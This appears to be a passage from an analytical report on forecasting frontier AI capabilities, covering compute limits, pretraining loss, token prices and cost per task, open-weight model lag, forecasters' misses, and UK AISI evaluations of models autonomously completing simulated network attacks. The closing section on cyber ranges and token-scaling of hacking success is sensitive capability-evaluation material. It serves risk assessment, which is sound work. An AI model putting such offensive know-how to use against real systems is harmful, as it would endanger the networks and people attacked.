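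Even so, they favour the proposal. They argue that nearly every way of slowing AI builds up a stockpile, which does net harm only if the later burst outweighs the time gained. Companies might also lift the limits slowly enough to avoid a burst. They expect others would notice blatant gaming and could then improve the standard. They would like the proposal much more if it also limited algorithmic progress, and they want a reasonable third party to judge compliance, since Pachocki doesn't say who would. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, prefers to cap the compute companies use for research.

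The argument for going ahead depends on whether a weak limit would lead to better ones or take their place. Larsen and colleagues think a weak limit would probably help, but they offer this as a judgement without direct evidence.

### Loss as an early warning

A developer can measure a model's loss as soon as pretraining ends, before turning the model into a product, and can estimate it even earlier by extrapolating from smaller runs. Loss therefore gives developers earlier information than benchmark scores do. The public has had almost no early warning from loss, because OpenAI published GPT-3.5's loss about four years after the model appeared.

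Forecasts from past losses have been poor. Extending the old trend from February 2026 would have predicted a fall of less than 0.02 by November, but METR's fitted line falls by about 0.12. Even an accurate forecast of loss would not show which abilities to expect. Pachocki writes that he doesn't know which abilities will appear between losses of 0.68 and 0.70, and that developers may not be testing for them. OpenAI's sample is all code, so it could miss a gain in biology.

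A company would find it hard to fake a low pretraining loss on text that an independent tester keeps private, but it could quite easily make its loss look worse than it is. A limit based on loss would give companies a reason to do so.

If the developer of an open-weight model releases the version from before post-training, outsiders can measure its loss without estimating its training compute. But loss is least useful for judging when many people can afford an ability, because a developer behind the frontier can add abilities through distillation during post-training without changing its model's pretraining loss.

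## Price per token and cost per completed task

Providers set one price for input tokens, which make up the user's request, and a higher one for output tokens, which the model writes. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) traces the input price from $60 per million tokens for GPT-3 in 2020 to $1 for GPT-5.6 Luna in 2026, a fall of about 2x a year. That rate is a poor guide to how fast the price of any one ability fell, because Luna can do far more than GPT-3 could.

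Du (2026) sorted models by price in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*. Input prices in the cheapest tier, under $0.50 per million tokens, halved every 1.1 years, while those in the top tier, over $5, showed almost no trend. But a new model that matches last year's flagship for $2 counts as mid-tier, so the top tier's average can't fall below $5 even when the same ability gets cheaper. To measure how fast an ability gets cheaper, researchers have to compare the prices of equally capable models over time.

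### A price trend at fixed quality

Epoch AI did this in 2025 for six benchmarks. Its researchers took the score of a well-known model, found the cheapest model at each date that scored at least as well, and fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the prices. One of their targets was GPT-4's 33% on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions on which guessing gives 25%. These models successively set the lowest price for that score:

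| Date | Cheapest model scoring at least 33% | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | $37.50 |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | $15.00 |
| February 2024 | Mistral Large | $6.00 |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | $0.50 |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | $0.13 |
| December 2024 | Phi 4 | $0.12 |

Epoch AI reports a decline of 40x a year for this score. Comparing only the first and last prices gives a 312-fold fall in 21 months, or about 27x a year. Epoch AI's fitted line is steeper because it starts at $53, above GPT-4's actual price, and ends at $0.08, below Phi 4's. The choice of dates affects the rate even more. The price fell at about 130x a year for the first 14 months, then hardly moved for the next seven.

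Across all the benchmarks and target scores, prices fell by 9x to 900x a year. They fell most slowly for matching GPT-3.5 Turbo on tests of general knowledge and simple coding. They fell fastest for matching GPT-4o's 53% on GPQA Diamond, from $7.50 in May 2024 to $0.12 in December. That is a 62-fold drop in seven months, so the 900x figure is Epoch AI's extrapolation to a full year. Epoch AI warned that the fastest declines were the most recent and might not last.

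Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) called the 2025 trend less than ideal evidence. The trend leaves out reasoning models, and developers can make a price fall look larger than it is by tuning small models to benchmarks.

### Why later estimates are lower

*The Price of Progress*, by Gundlach and colleagues, gives the slower rate of 5x to 10x a year. It calculates the price of a whole benchmark run by multiplying the number of tokens each model used, including reasoning tokens, by the lowest available token price. It then estimates how that price changed over time for a given score, using only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score.

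| Benchmark | Yearly fall, all models (90% interval) | Open-weight models only | Open-weight, after hardware gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 5.3x (2.4x to 11.5x) | 4.6x | 3.2x |
| Mock AIME (school maths contest) | 11.7x (5.3x to 25.9x) | 4.7x | 3.3x |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 4.7x (0.7x to 32x) | too little data | too little data |

The open-weight column is meant to remove the effect of competition. Any company can run an open-weight model and sell access to it, so sellers can't charge much more than their computing costs. Prices for all models fell faster than open-weight prices, by a further 1.15x a year on the science questions and 2.5x on the maths, which Gundlach and colleagues attribute to shrinking profit margins. Dividing the open-weight rates by 1.43, to account for hardware getting 30% cheaper each year, leaves about 3x a year for algorithms,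 which include better training data and distillation.

Better hardware may still account for some of that 3x, because the 30% figure leaves out improvements in memory and the links between chips. A November 2026 item in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6x in a year while computing capacity grew 2.6x. If chips improved for inference in the same way during 2024 and 2025, the algorithmic share would fall from 3.2x to about 1.8x a year.

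Gundlach and colleagues give three reasons why their estimates are lower than Epoch AI's. They count the extra tokens that newer models use, and they have almost ten times as many models per benchmark. Their data also start in April 2024, after the price of matching GPT-4 on GPQA Diamond had fallen 75-fold.

In both studies, prices fall fastest for the highest scores. In *The Price of Progress*, the cost of reaching the top band of GPQA Diamond scores fell 31x a year, compared with 1.7x for the lowest band. A new dangerous ability would probably start in the top band, so an estimate of 5x to 10x a year could be too low for it, although only recent models reach that band and the record is short. The evidence is weakest for software repair, the closest of the three tests to hacking, where the interval is wide enough to include no fall in price.

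### Cheaper tokens, dearer tasks

A user who wants a job done cares about the total bill:

> Cost per completed task = tokens per attempt × price per token ÷ success rate

Dividing by the success rate accounts for failed attempts. It assumes that the user can recognise a failure and that each new attempt has the same chance of success. Here is an invented example:

| | Price per million tokens | Tokens per attempt | Success rate | Cost per completed task |
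|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best model, year 1 | $10 | 50,000 | 50% | $1.00 |
| Best model, year 2 | $4 | 1,000,000 | 80% | $5.00 |
| Cheaper model, year 3 | $1 | 500,000 | 80% | $0.63 |

From the first year to the second, the price of a token falls by 60%, but the cost of a completed task rises fivefold because the new model uses 20 times as many tokens. In the third year, a cheaper model matches the second-year success rate for an eighth of the cost. Someone tracking only token prices would see a steady decline and miss the second-year jump in cost per completed task.

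The best models have followed the same pattern as the first two rows. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the top-scoring model on their three benchmarks rose between 3x and 18x a year. On GPQA Diamond, scores improved about half as fast when they held the cost of a run constant. Spending mattered much less for maths and software repair.

Most of the extra tokens are reasoning that the user never sees. Across the reasoning models in *The Reasoning Tax* (2026), hidden reasoning made up a median of 94.7% of the cost of generated text. Users can set the reasoning effort on many models, and for GPT-5.5 on GPQA Diamond the share rose from 76.7% at high effort to 85.5% at the next setting up. Higher effort often improved accuracy only slightly.

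Turning reasoning off doesn't reliably save money either. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) found that agents make up for it by taking more steps. It also found that starting at the lowest effort and raising it only after a failed check succeeded at least as often as always using the highest effort, with a lower median cost once users' waiting time was counted. Evaluators who run every task at maximum effort may therefore overstate what a careful user would pay.

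The price per token can also mislead by rising while the cost of a task falls. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. According to Epoch AI, the cost of reaching that score fell about threefold, so the price per output token had nearly tripled.

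### Are agents becoming too expensive to use?

METR measures time horizons with no fixed limit on the cost of an attempt. Ord asked in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025) whether longer horizons were simply the result of more spending. Using a METR chart of time horizon against spending per task, he divided spending by time horizon to get an hourly cost, counting the hours a human would need for the same work.

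Each model has a sweet spot, where its hourly cost is lowest, and a saturation point, which Ord defined as the point where spending 10% more adds only 1% to the time horizon. Grok 4 cost $0.40 an hour at its sweet spot and $13 an hour at the start of its final plateau. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, the same as a human engineer. OpenAI's o3 cost $350 an hour at its full time horizon of an hour and a half.

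Models with longer horizons also tended to cost more per hour. Ord saw this as moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially and that practical use would increasingly lag behind METR's trend. He acknowledged having few models to work with. The chart also used estimated prices for OpenAI's reasoning models, which may have made them look several times too expensive.

*Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, takes the opposite view. Redwood followed it with a more detailed analysis of METR's data, which compares the cost of an agent's successful attempts with what a human would charge for the same task. For tasks near each model's 50% time horizon, the agent cost about 3% as much as the human, and this share did not rise as models improved. The time horizon also kept doubling about every three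 months when the analysis counted only successes that cost less than 1/32 of the human price.

Much of the disagreement comes from which cost each side divides by the time horizon. Ord used the spending limit that a model needs to reach a given horizon. A high limit lets the model finish some tasks much longer than its horizon, which raises the measured horizon. Dividing a budget large enough for a four-hour task by a horizon of 1.6 hours therefore overstates the cost per hour. In METR's data, GPT-5 completed tasks of one to two hours at a median cost of $1.29, while Ord's method needs a limit of more than $10 to get a horizon in that range.

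Redwood's 3% is also biased, because it counts only successful attempts, which tend to be cheaper. Including failures raised the cost of OpenAI's early reasoning models but made little difference for most others. Redwood also had to estimate costs, since METR's data mostly record total tokens without separating input from output. Its analysis is still the stronger evidence on what past tasks cost, because it covers more and newer models and measures spending on actual tasks.

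Neither analysis establishes what an attacker would pay. A company has little reason to use an agent that costs more than an employee, but someone planning a crime may be unable to hire an expert at any price, or may not want a witness. An agent could become useful to that person while it still costs more than human labour.

An expensive ability may also become cheaper. Epoch AI points out that Ord's figures leave out later price cuts because he compared models that were the best available at release. If the first AI able to do a complex job costs $50,000 each time, the cost would fall to $500 in two years at 10x a year, or in almost three years at 5x a year. Epoch AI adds that the decline may slow, since very small models may never make good general agents and heavily distilled ones seem more brittle.

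### METR's expenditure horizon

In July 2026 METR proposed measuring an agent's expenditure horizon, the amount of money at which the agent and a human achieve the same improvement on a problem. The agent gives better value on smaller budgets and the human on larger ones. The budget covers the agent's tokens, human labour and the computation for experiments.

METR examined the cost of human and AI work on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Interviews with two prolific contributors suggested that a 1% speed-up takes about 16 hours of work, or $2,400 at $150 an hour, which METR rounded to $2,500. It then spent more than $10,000 on six agent attempts that started from a March 2026 record of about 86 seconds.

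The agents' expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,000. At $2,500 per 1% of speed-up, even the highest corresponds to only about 1.2%. The apparent progress of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR re-tested their final programs, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real gains. Experiments accounted for 70% to 90% of the cost of most attempts, so cheaper tokens alone would have saved little.

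The human side of the comparison is a rough estimate, and METR tested agents working alone, not people working with agents. The agents' developers may also have trained them on this problem. The measure stops working once an agent's returns no longer diminish faster than a human's, because the two curves then never cross. The measure would be useful for dangerous abilities if someone could estimate what skilled people achieve with each extra dollar, but that is harder for secret or illegal work than for a contest with a public record.

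### From the best model to a home computer

Price matters less once an ability reaches open-weight models, which no developer can withdraw. According to Epoch AI, these models trailed closed ones by four months in early 2026. That lag corresponds to 8 ECI points, about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports a slightly shorter lag of around three months in October 2025.

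Hacking ability has taken somewhat longer to spread. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, compares the open-weight GLM-5.2 with earlier closed models. GLM-5.2 matched models released four months earlier on short, specific hacking tasks, but on long simulated attacks it only got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. AISI's internal tests in 2025 had shown a gap of 6 to 10 months. The delay for the newer GLM-5.3 was 6 to 7 months, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a gap of about 7 months on a visual reasoning test that uses IKEA furniture assembly.

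*How far behind are open models* estimates that open models first passed each score 8 to 10 months after closed models on private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months after them on public ones. The delay had grown since DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. Faulty hosting by outside companies could explain some of the delay on private benchmarks, since it can lower an open model's scores.

| Estimate | Ability | Delay |
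|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General index | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models*, 2026 | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |
| Epoch AI, August 2025 | Models that fit on a home graphics card | 6 to 12 months |

The last row shows how long it takes before a single gaming card can run a model that matches the best closed model. Epoch AI's analysis, as reproduced on Longterm Wiki, uses Nvidia's RTX 5090, which cost under $2,500. Epoch warns that developers are more likely to tune small models to benchmarks, so the delay in real use may be longer. The delay is also longer for phones. Tunguz, an investor, counts 23 months until a phone could run a model that matched GPT-4o, but his evidence is a single, fairly easy coding test.

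All of these estimates give the age of the closed models that today's open ones match, which may differ from the time it will take to match today's best closed model. In June 2026, for example, GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index, equalling a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model was already at 60 (yaroslavvb, 2026, *How far behind is open-source AI?*). AISI likewise cautions that its result doesn't predict when open models will match the large jumps in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

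### How much warning prices give

Prices come too late to warn that an ability is about to exist, and they don't help with models that developers keep private. But once a model with a dangerous ability is on sale, its cost per task is the natural starting point for estimating when many people could afford to use it. If that cost falls 5x to 10x a year, a 100-fold drop takes two to three years. An open-weight model with the same ability may be released much sooner, so governments should plan around whichever date is earlier.

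Extrapolations of token prices have predicted later prices poorly. If the price of matching GPT-4 on GPQA Diamond had kept falling 40x a year after December 2024, it would have reached about $0.001 per million tokens by late March 2026. The lowest input price among the 318 models that Du collected that month was $0.01, ten times higher. Annual declines of 5x to 10x would have put the price between $0.006 and $0.015, which is much closer, although the cheapest model on the list may not match GPT-4.

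Providers' pricing decisions distort the measure too. In early 2025 DeepSeek charged $0.55 per million input tokens for R1, while OpenAI charged $15 for o1. Du concludes that the premium for reasoning models reflected market power rather than cost. That is plausible, but R1 may also have been cheaper to run, and its low price doesn't prove that DeepSeek made a profit. Gundlach and colleagues excluded models priced at zero, which they took to be promotional offers. A provider that subsidises its model can make an ability look cheap before the cost of running the model has fallen. If investors then demand profits, the price can rise with no change in the technology.

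Cost per completed task is harder to manipulate than price per token, because an independent tester can count the tokens and check the results. For an open-weight model, the tester can also use the cost of renting the chips instead of the provider's price, which isn't possible for a closed model. But a tester who uses too little effort or poor tools will overstate what a determined user would have to pay.

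## Which inputs have best forecast capability scores

Providers set a token price only once a model is ready to sell, so forecasts of new capabilities have to rely on earlier measures: spending, chips, methods or loss. But most of these have risen steadily alongside capability scores for years, and any two steadily rising series will correlate whether or not one causes the other.

In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) plotted two measures of general ability against training compute and then against release date. Each of the four straight lines accounted for more than 91% of the variation among the leading models. By this standard, release date explains ability about as well as compute does, even though a release date can't make a model better.

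Other tests can help distinguish between the candidate inputs. A forecaster can back-test a trend by fitting it to older models and checking it on newer ones. Researchers can compare models that one developer released together, built with the same methods but different amounts of compute, so that release date doesn't affect the comparison. When progress speeds up or slows down, they can also check which inputs changed pace first.

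### Compute against the calendar

Pimpale and colleagues back-tested six forecasting methods on 38 models and six benchmarks. Each method starts from either a release date or training compute. Two predict a benchmark score directly, using an S-shaped curve that is flat near 0% and 100% and steep in between. The other four first estimate a model's general ability and then convert it into a benchmark score. The measure of general ability is either Elo or PC-1. Elo is the model's rating on Chatbot Arena, where people compare two models' answers and pick the better one. PC-1 is the single number that best summarises a model's scores across many benchmarks.

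They sorted the models into four groups by release date. For each group after the first, they fitted each method to all the earlier groups and predicted the group's scores. The table gives the typical error for leading models, in percentage points of benchmark score.

| Route to the benchmark score | Starting from release date | Starting from training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 12.5 | 11.9 |
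| Through Elo | 9.5 | 19.7 |
| Through PC-1 | 8.2 | 10.5 |

Release date combined with PC-1 gave the best forecasts. Compute forecast as well as release date on the direct route but worse on the other two, even though Pimpale and colleagues had adjusted it for models trained on an inefficient mix of parameters and text. Release date probably does better than compute because it reflects better methods as well as more compute.

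Training compute predicted the scores of all the models, rather than only the leaders, with an error of 10.2 points, compared with 14.6 for release date. Developers release small models alongside large ones, so models with similar release dates can differ widely in capability. Compute is therefore more useful to a regulator who wants to estimate how capable a particular model is, while release date works about as well for forecasting when the frontier will reach a given level. PC-1 and Elo had smaller errors than either input, at 6.8 and 8.0 points, but they are available only after someone has tested the finished model.

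These errors are calculated from little data. Leading models are scarce by definition, some of the test windows covered only two months, and none of the six benchmarks tests agents. Pimpale and colleagues also forecast agent scores from release date and Elo, but they did not back-test those forecasts or compare them with forecasts from compute, because developers no longer published compute for most leading models.

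The agent tasks included Cybench, a set of hacking exercises. The forecast score for January 2026 was 55% with simple tools and 66% with the best available ones. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives the actual score at the end of 2025 as 82%. The median forecaster in Epoch AI's survey had expected 62%. The same forecasters were almost exactly right about FrontierMath, where they predicted 40% and the actual score was 40.7%, and fairly close on the other three benchmarks. Cybench, the benchmark closest to a dangerous capability, was the only one they missed badly.

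The tools around a model also strongly affect its score, and neither compute nor the date directly accounts for them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the software repairs in SWE-bench Verified with Pimpale and colleagues' simple tools and 62.2% with the best public set-up. They expected models to reach 90% by March 2026 with good tools and by January 2028 with simple ones. They thought agents would match human experts on RE-Bench, a test of machine-learning research, around December 2026, but with a wide interval, from August 2025 to May 2033.

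David Owen's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024) found that training compute predicted the average score on BIG-Bench, a large collection of varied tasks, but not scores on individual tasks, according to a summary by Pimpale and colleagues. Compute may therefore be a poor predictor of a dangerous capability, which is much more like a single task than an average.

### Compute with the methods held fixed

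Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, make the best case for compute. They start from two trends at OpenAI. From 2018 to 2025 its research compute, meaning both training runs and experiments, grew at a steady rate, and its models' time horizons grew at nearly the same rate. They then assume that algorithms improve only as developers add compute for experiments. Everything then traces back to total research compute, which gives a simple rule:

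> Future growth in time horizon = future growth in compute × (past growth in time horizon ÷ past growth in compute)

Growth here means growth on a log scale. If the growth rate of compute halves, the growth rate of time horizons halves too.

Two steady trends would fit many other theories too, so Whitfill and colleagues also compared models within two open-weight families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Across 30 data points and about four orders of magnitude of compute, a single slope explained 90.6% of the variation in time horizon within families, or 94.9% after they corrected for the larger Llama models having trained on no more text than the smaller ones. This is decent evidence that more compute with the same recipe lengthens time horizons. However, they estimated the Qwen horizons from other benchmarks, ran METR's tasks less carefully than usual on the Llama models, and saw gains level off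 slightly at the highest compute levels.

OpenAI projected that its compute growth would slow from about 2028. Whitfill and colleagues calculate that, under this rule, the slowdown would delay the first agent with a one-month horizon at 50% reliability from 2029 to 2033. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years.

So far, the evidence from 2026 goes against them. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that time horizons now double every 3.6 months and that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. Horizons are therefore growing 10x a year, up from 3.3x when they doubled every seven months. For the rule to hold, research compute would also have to grow about 10x a year. Spending at OpenAI and Anthropic is estimated to grow 3x to 4x a year, which gives only 4.5x to 6x after multiplying by 1.49 for better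 chips. If horizons keep doubling at the current pace, they will reach one month around the middle of 2027.

The rule could fail if AI systems that do research speed up algorithmic progress. Whitfill and colleagues exclude this possibility by assuming that compute, not research labour, limits that progress, an assumption they acknowledge is contestable. They expected no compute slowdown before 2028, but one could still weaken the rule later.

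### What changed before the 2024 break

ECI growth rose from 6 to 14 points a year when the first reasoning models came out in September 2024. To check whether progress had sped up, Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity at a fixed date, to the ECI and three other measures. It fitted each curve to the models released up to a certain date, scored it mainly on how well it predicted the next six months of releases, then moved the date forward and repeated the test.

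Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, gave the best fit on the ECI, METR's time horizons and a maths index. The line for reasoning models starts higher and rises two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves fit each measure nearly as well, so the test supports a speed-up but doesn't establish its size. Nobody could have forecast with the two-line fit in mid-2024, because no reasoning models were public yet.

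A cost measure that was a leading indicator should have changed pace shortly before September 2024. The table draws on Epoch AI's dashboard and on the price, chip and loss records from earlier sections.

| Measure | Before September 2024 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for the largest language models | Up 5x a year since 2020 | No visible change |
| Cost of the largest training runs | Up 3.5x a year | No visible change |
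| FLOP per dollar | Up about 6% a year | Up roughly 2x a year from late 2024 |
| OpenAI's pretraining loss | Down 0.022 a year | Same rate until February 2026 |
| Price of matching GPT-4 on GPQA Diamond | Down 130x a year until May, then flat | Still flat in December |
| Computing power of AI chips sold per quarter | Up about 6x in 2023 | Up about 2.5x a year since 2024 |

None of the usual measures gave a usable warning. Epoch AI publishes a single growth rate for training compute since 2020 and another for cost. A single rate could hide a modest change in growth but would be unlikely to hide a doubling. FLOP per dollar began improving faster too late to serve as a warning. The price of matching GPT-4 had stopped falling by the time the first reasoning models arrived.

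Algorithmic efficiency is harder to date. Ho and colleagues' estimate has an unexplained jump at Llama 3.1, in July 2024, but they published the estimate a year after the break.

Chip sales come closest to an early signal. The total computing power of chips sold grew about sixfold in 2023, a year or so before scores began rising faster, and the extra chips may have let developers try large-scale reinforcement learning. However, this is weak evidence because it is a single coincidence, and scores kept rising at the faster rate long after chip growth had slowed.

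The size of the break is a problem for cost measures too. If scores rise with the logarithm of effective compute, as Ho and colleagues assumed, going from 6 to 14 points a year would mean effective compute growing about 600x a year instead of 15x. Even the top of Ho's range for algorithmic progress gives growth of only 260x, so something outside the formula must have contributed.

According to Epoch AI, developers made heavier use of reinforcement learning, models began to write out their reasoning, and providers used more computation on each answer, all within the same few months. Of the usual measures, only cost per task directly reflects the extra computation per answer, and only after the model is on sale.

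The date of the break is also less clear for time horizons. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) puts their doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in the first part of 2025, which looks more like a gradual speed-up than a break. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* compares growth of about 3x a year before 2024 with about 10x in early 2026, and predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of compute spending. The slowdown hadn't happened by November 2026.

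Some of the apparent change may come from the test. METR (2026) cautioned in January that the trend is somewhat sensitive to the mix of tasks. It had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the times for the rest.

Anthropic's progress then sped up again. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, dates the doubling that METR estimated there to about October 2025. This time one cost measure, FLOP per dollar, had already been growing quickly for about a year. But if annual growth in FLOP per dollar rose from 6% to 100% while spending and methods grew as before, effective compute would grow only about a quarter faster on a log scale.

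*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's guess that AI systems caused perhaps 80% of the current speed-up. If that is right, the most important input was research labour done by AI, which appears in none of the four cost measures until it has already improved a model. The estimate greatly changed Lifland and colleagues' forecasts of when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. In August, the most bullish of them gave a 50% chance of that happening before 2029. In November, all of them expected it in 2027.

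### How far the forecasts missed

Forecasters who knew about all these inputs still got the pace wrong. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions, including his own. In March 2025 he had argued that pretraining, reinforcement learning, extra computation at the time of use and better agent tools would all keep working until 2028. So far they have, but his numerical forecasts for a "continuation of trend" were mostly too low.

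Cotra (2026) reports a similar underestimate in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. In January 2026, the long-run trend implied a 50% time horizon of just under 20 hours by the end of the year, and she raised her guess to 24 hours in case progress was speeding up. By March, METR had already estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, though the interval was 5.3 to 66 hours.

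| Forecaster | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Todd | 32% on FrontierMath at the end of 2026 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd | 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, at the end of 2026 | 53% at the end of 2025 |
| Most forecasters | 80% time horizon of 3 hours at the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Cotra | 50% time horizon of 24 hours at the end of 2026 | About a work week by November, on a newer set of tasks |
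| Superforecasters | $90 billion in yearly revenue for OpenAI and Anthropic combined at the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July |
| Over 1,000 AI researchers, median | AI solves a famous open maths problem around 2054 | September 2026 |

Superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events, made the largest errors, along with the general public. Leaders of AI companies were the main group that erred towards optimism, and only slightly. Todd estimates that what they expected within six months took six to 18 months.

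Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster pace of progress would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He had corrected this by the end of the year. With only a handful of leading models as evidence, forecasters can take a year or more to recognise that a trend has changed, which leaves much less warning than the forecast was supposed to give.

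He also misjudged how benchmark scores rise. Going from 2% to 4% is about as big a step as going from 10% to 20%, because each roughly doubles the odds of a correct answer, so a straight line drawn through low percentages will fall far behind later scores. Pimpale and colleagues' S-shaped curves avoid this mistake.

Other forecasts were too high. Greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments for an eight-hour time horizon by August 2025, based on developers greatly scaling up reinforcement learning and finishing training runs much bigger than GPT-4's. The bigger runs happened on schedule without the expected jump in ability, and METR measured GPT-5's time horizon at about two hours and 17 minutes.

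### Tasks that a computer can check

Nearly all of this evidence concerns tasks with checkable answers. The three measures on which Epoch AI found a speed-up rely heavily on programming and maths problems, where software can mark an answer right or wrong and so give reinforcement learning a clear signal.

Kinniment and colleagues included work that calls for judgement alongside the longer tasks in METR's November 2026 update. In one exercise, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to score, and Newsroom America reports that the researchers found none of the evaluations useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The doubling every 3.6 months therefore describes only part of what a researcher does.

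*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) found an even larger gap in everyday work. It compared time horizons extrapolated from ECI scores with figures that OpenAI and Google released on their own use of AI. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Some gap was inevitable because the comparison mixes tidy test problems with messy internal projects, and METR cautions that its tasks are much cleaner than real jobs. But the gap at OpenAI also grew between June and October, so benchmark trends may have overstated the pace of progress as well as the level of capability.

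Dangerous abilities differ in how easily a computer can check them. A program can confirm within seconds whether an attack on software worked, so hacking is the kind of skill that reinforcement learning improves quickly, and forecasters underestimated it. Confirming a biological result usually takes laboratory work, often over days or weeks. Trends in general scores are therefore probably a better guide to hacking than to biology.

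## Hacking ability and the cost measures that moved before it

Hacking has the best measurement record of any dangerous capability. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models on it since 2023 and publishes dates, token budgets and some costs. Its results let us check whether any cost measure changed before hacking ability did.

### What the UK's tests found

AISI uses two kinds of test. In a capture-the-flag exercise, a model must find a weakness in a small system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. A cyber range is a simulated network of many machines, where the model must carry out an attack from start to finish. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the best models of 2024 could barely complete beginner tasks, and no model completed an expert one before April 2025.

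AISI calculated time horizons for hacking exercises, as METR does for software work. It used an 80% success rate and allowed at most 2.5 million tokens per exercise. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* puts the horizon at 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was on sale by October 2025. In November 2025, AISI estimated that horizons were doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months, and leaving out any single model gave a figure between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

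Even the faster trend soon greatly underestimated the models. Starting from Sonnet 4.5 and doubling every 4.7 months gives a horizon of about 40 minutes in April 2026. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced that month, solved all six of AISI's exercises of eight hours or more on every attempt. Sonnet 4.5 may have been a little off the trend line, but that can't explain an error of more than tenfold. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 always solved five of the six, and the last one too once AISI removed the token cap.

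AISI couldn't say whether the two models were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend. Its longest exercise takes an expert 12 hours, and it had timed few people on its longest exercises, so the test could no longer measure the models' full ability.

### More tokens, more successes

The cap of 2.5 million tokens keeps results comparable over time but understates what models can do. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI and the security firm Irregular gave models much larger budgets, with AISI allowing 50 million tokens per attempt. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points, and models solved about 8% of the tasks only after using more than 10 million tokens.

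Larger budgets rarely changed results for older models, which tended to lose track of what they were doing. Models released in November 2025 could make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual budget. AISI later found that the newest models scored even higher with more than 100 million tokens.

The Decoder reports that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by testing whether an attack succeeds. It also reports that models reached their best scores on HealthBench, a medical test, within the standard budget, so extra tokens didn't help there. Hacking gives an agent quick feedback, so spending more on inference helps more with hacking than with most tasks.

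This affects any estimate of when a dangerous ability first appeared. A tester with a small budget may report that a model can't do something that a patient user could get it to do by spending a few dollars more. The model's training cost and training compute are the same in both cases.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations, rather than putting it on general sale, so that they could secure their software. The programme, called Project Glasswing, included up to $100 million in usage credits.

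In AISI's first tests, Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of expert-level tasks. It was also the first model to finish "The Last Ones", a range that simulates a 32-step attack on a company network and would take a person about 20 hours. It finished the range in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. AISI then tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts. The newer version also finished a second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, which the first version never did.

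Both ranges were easier than most real targets because they had no active defenders and did not penalize the model for actions that would have set off an alarm. The results show that Mythos Preview could take over small, poorly defended networks once it was inside them.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) gathered the public evidence two months later. It separates finding a software flaw from exploiting it, which means turning the flaw into a working attack. For exploitation, Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index and fitted a straight line to the scores since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the line (90% interval of 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (interval of 1 to 5 months).

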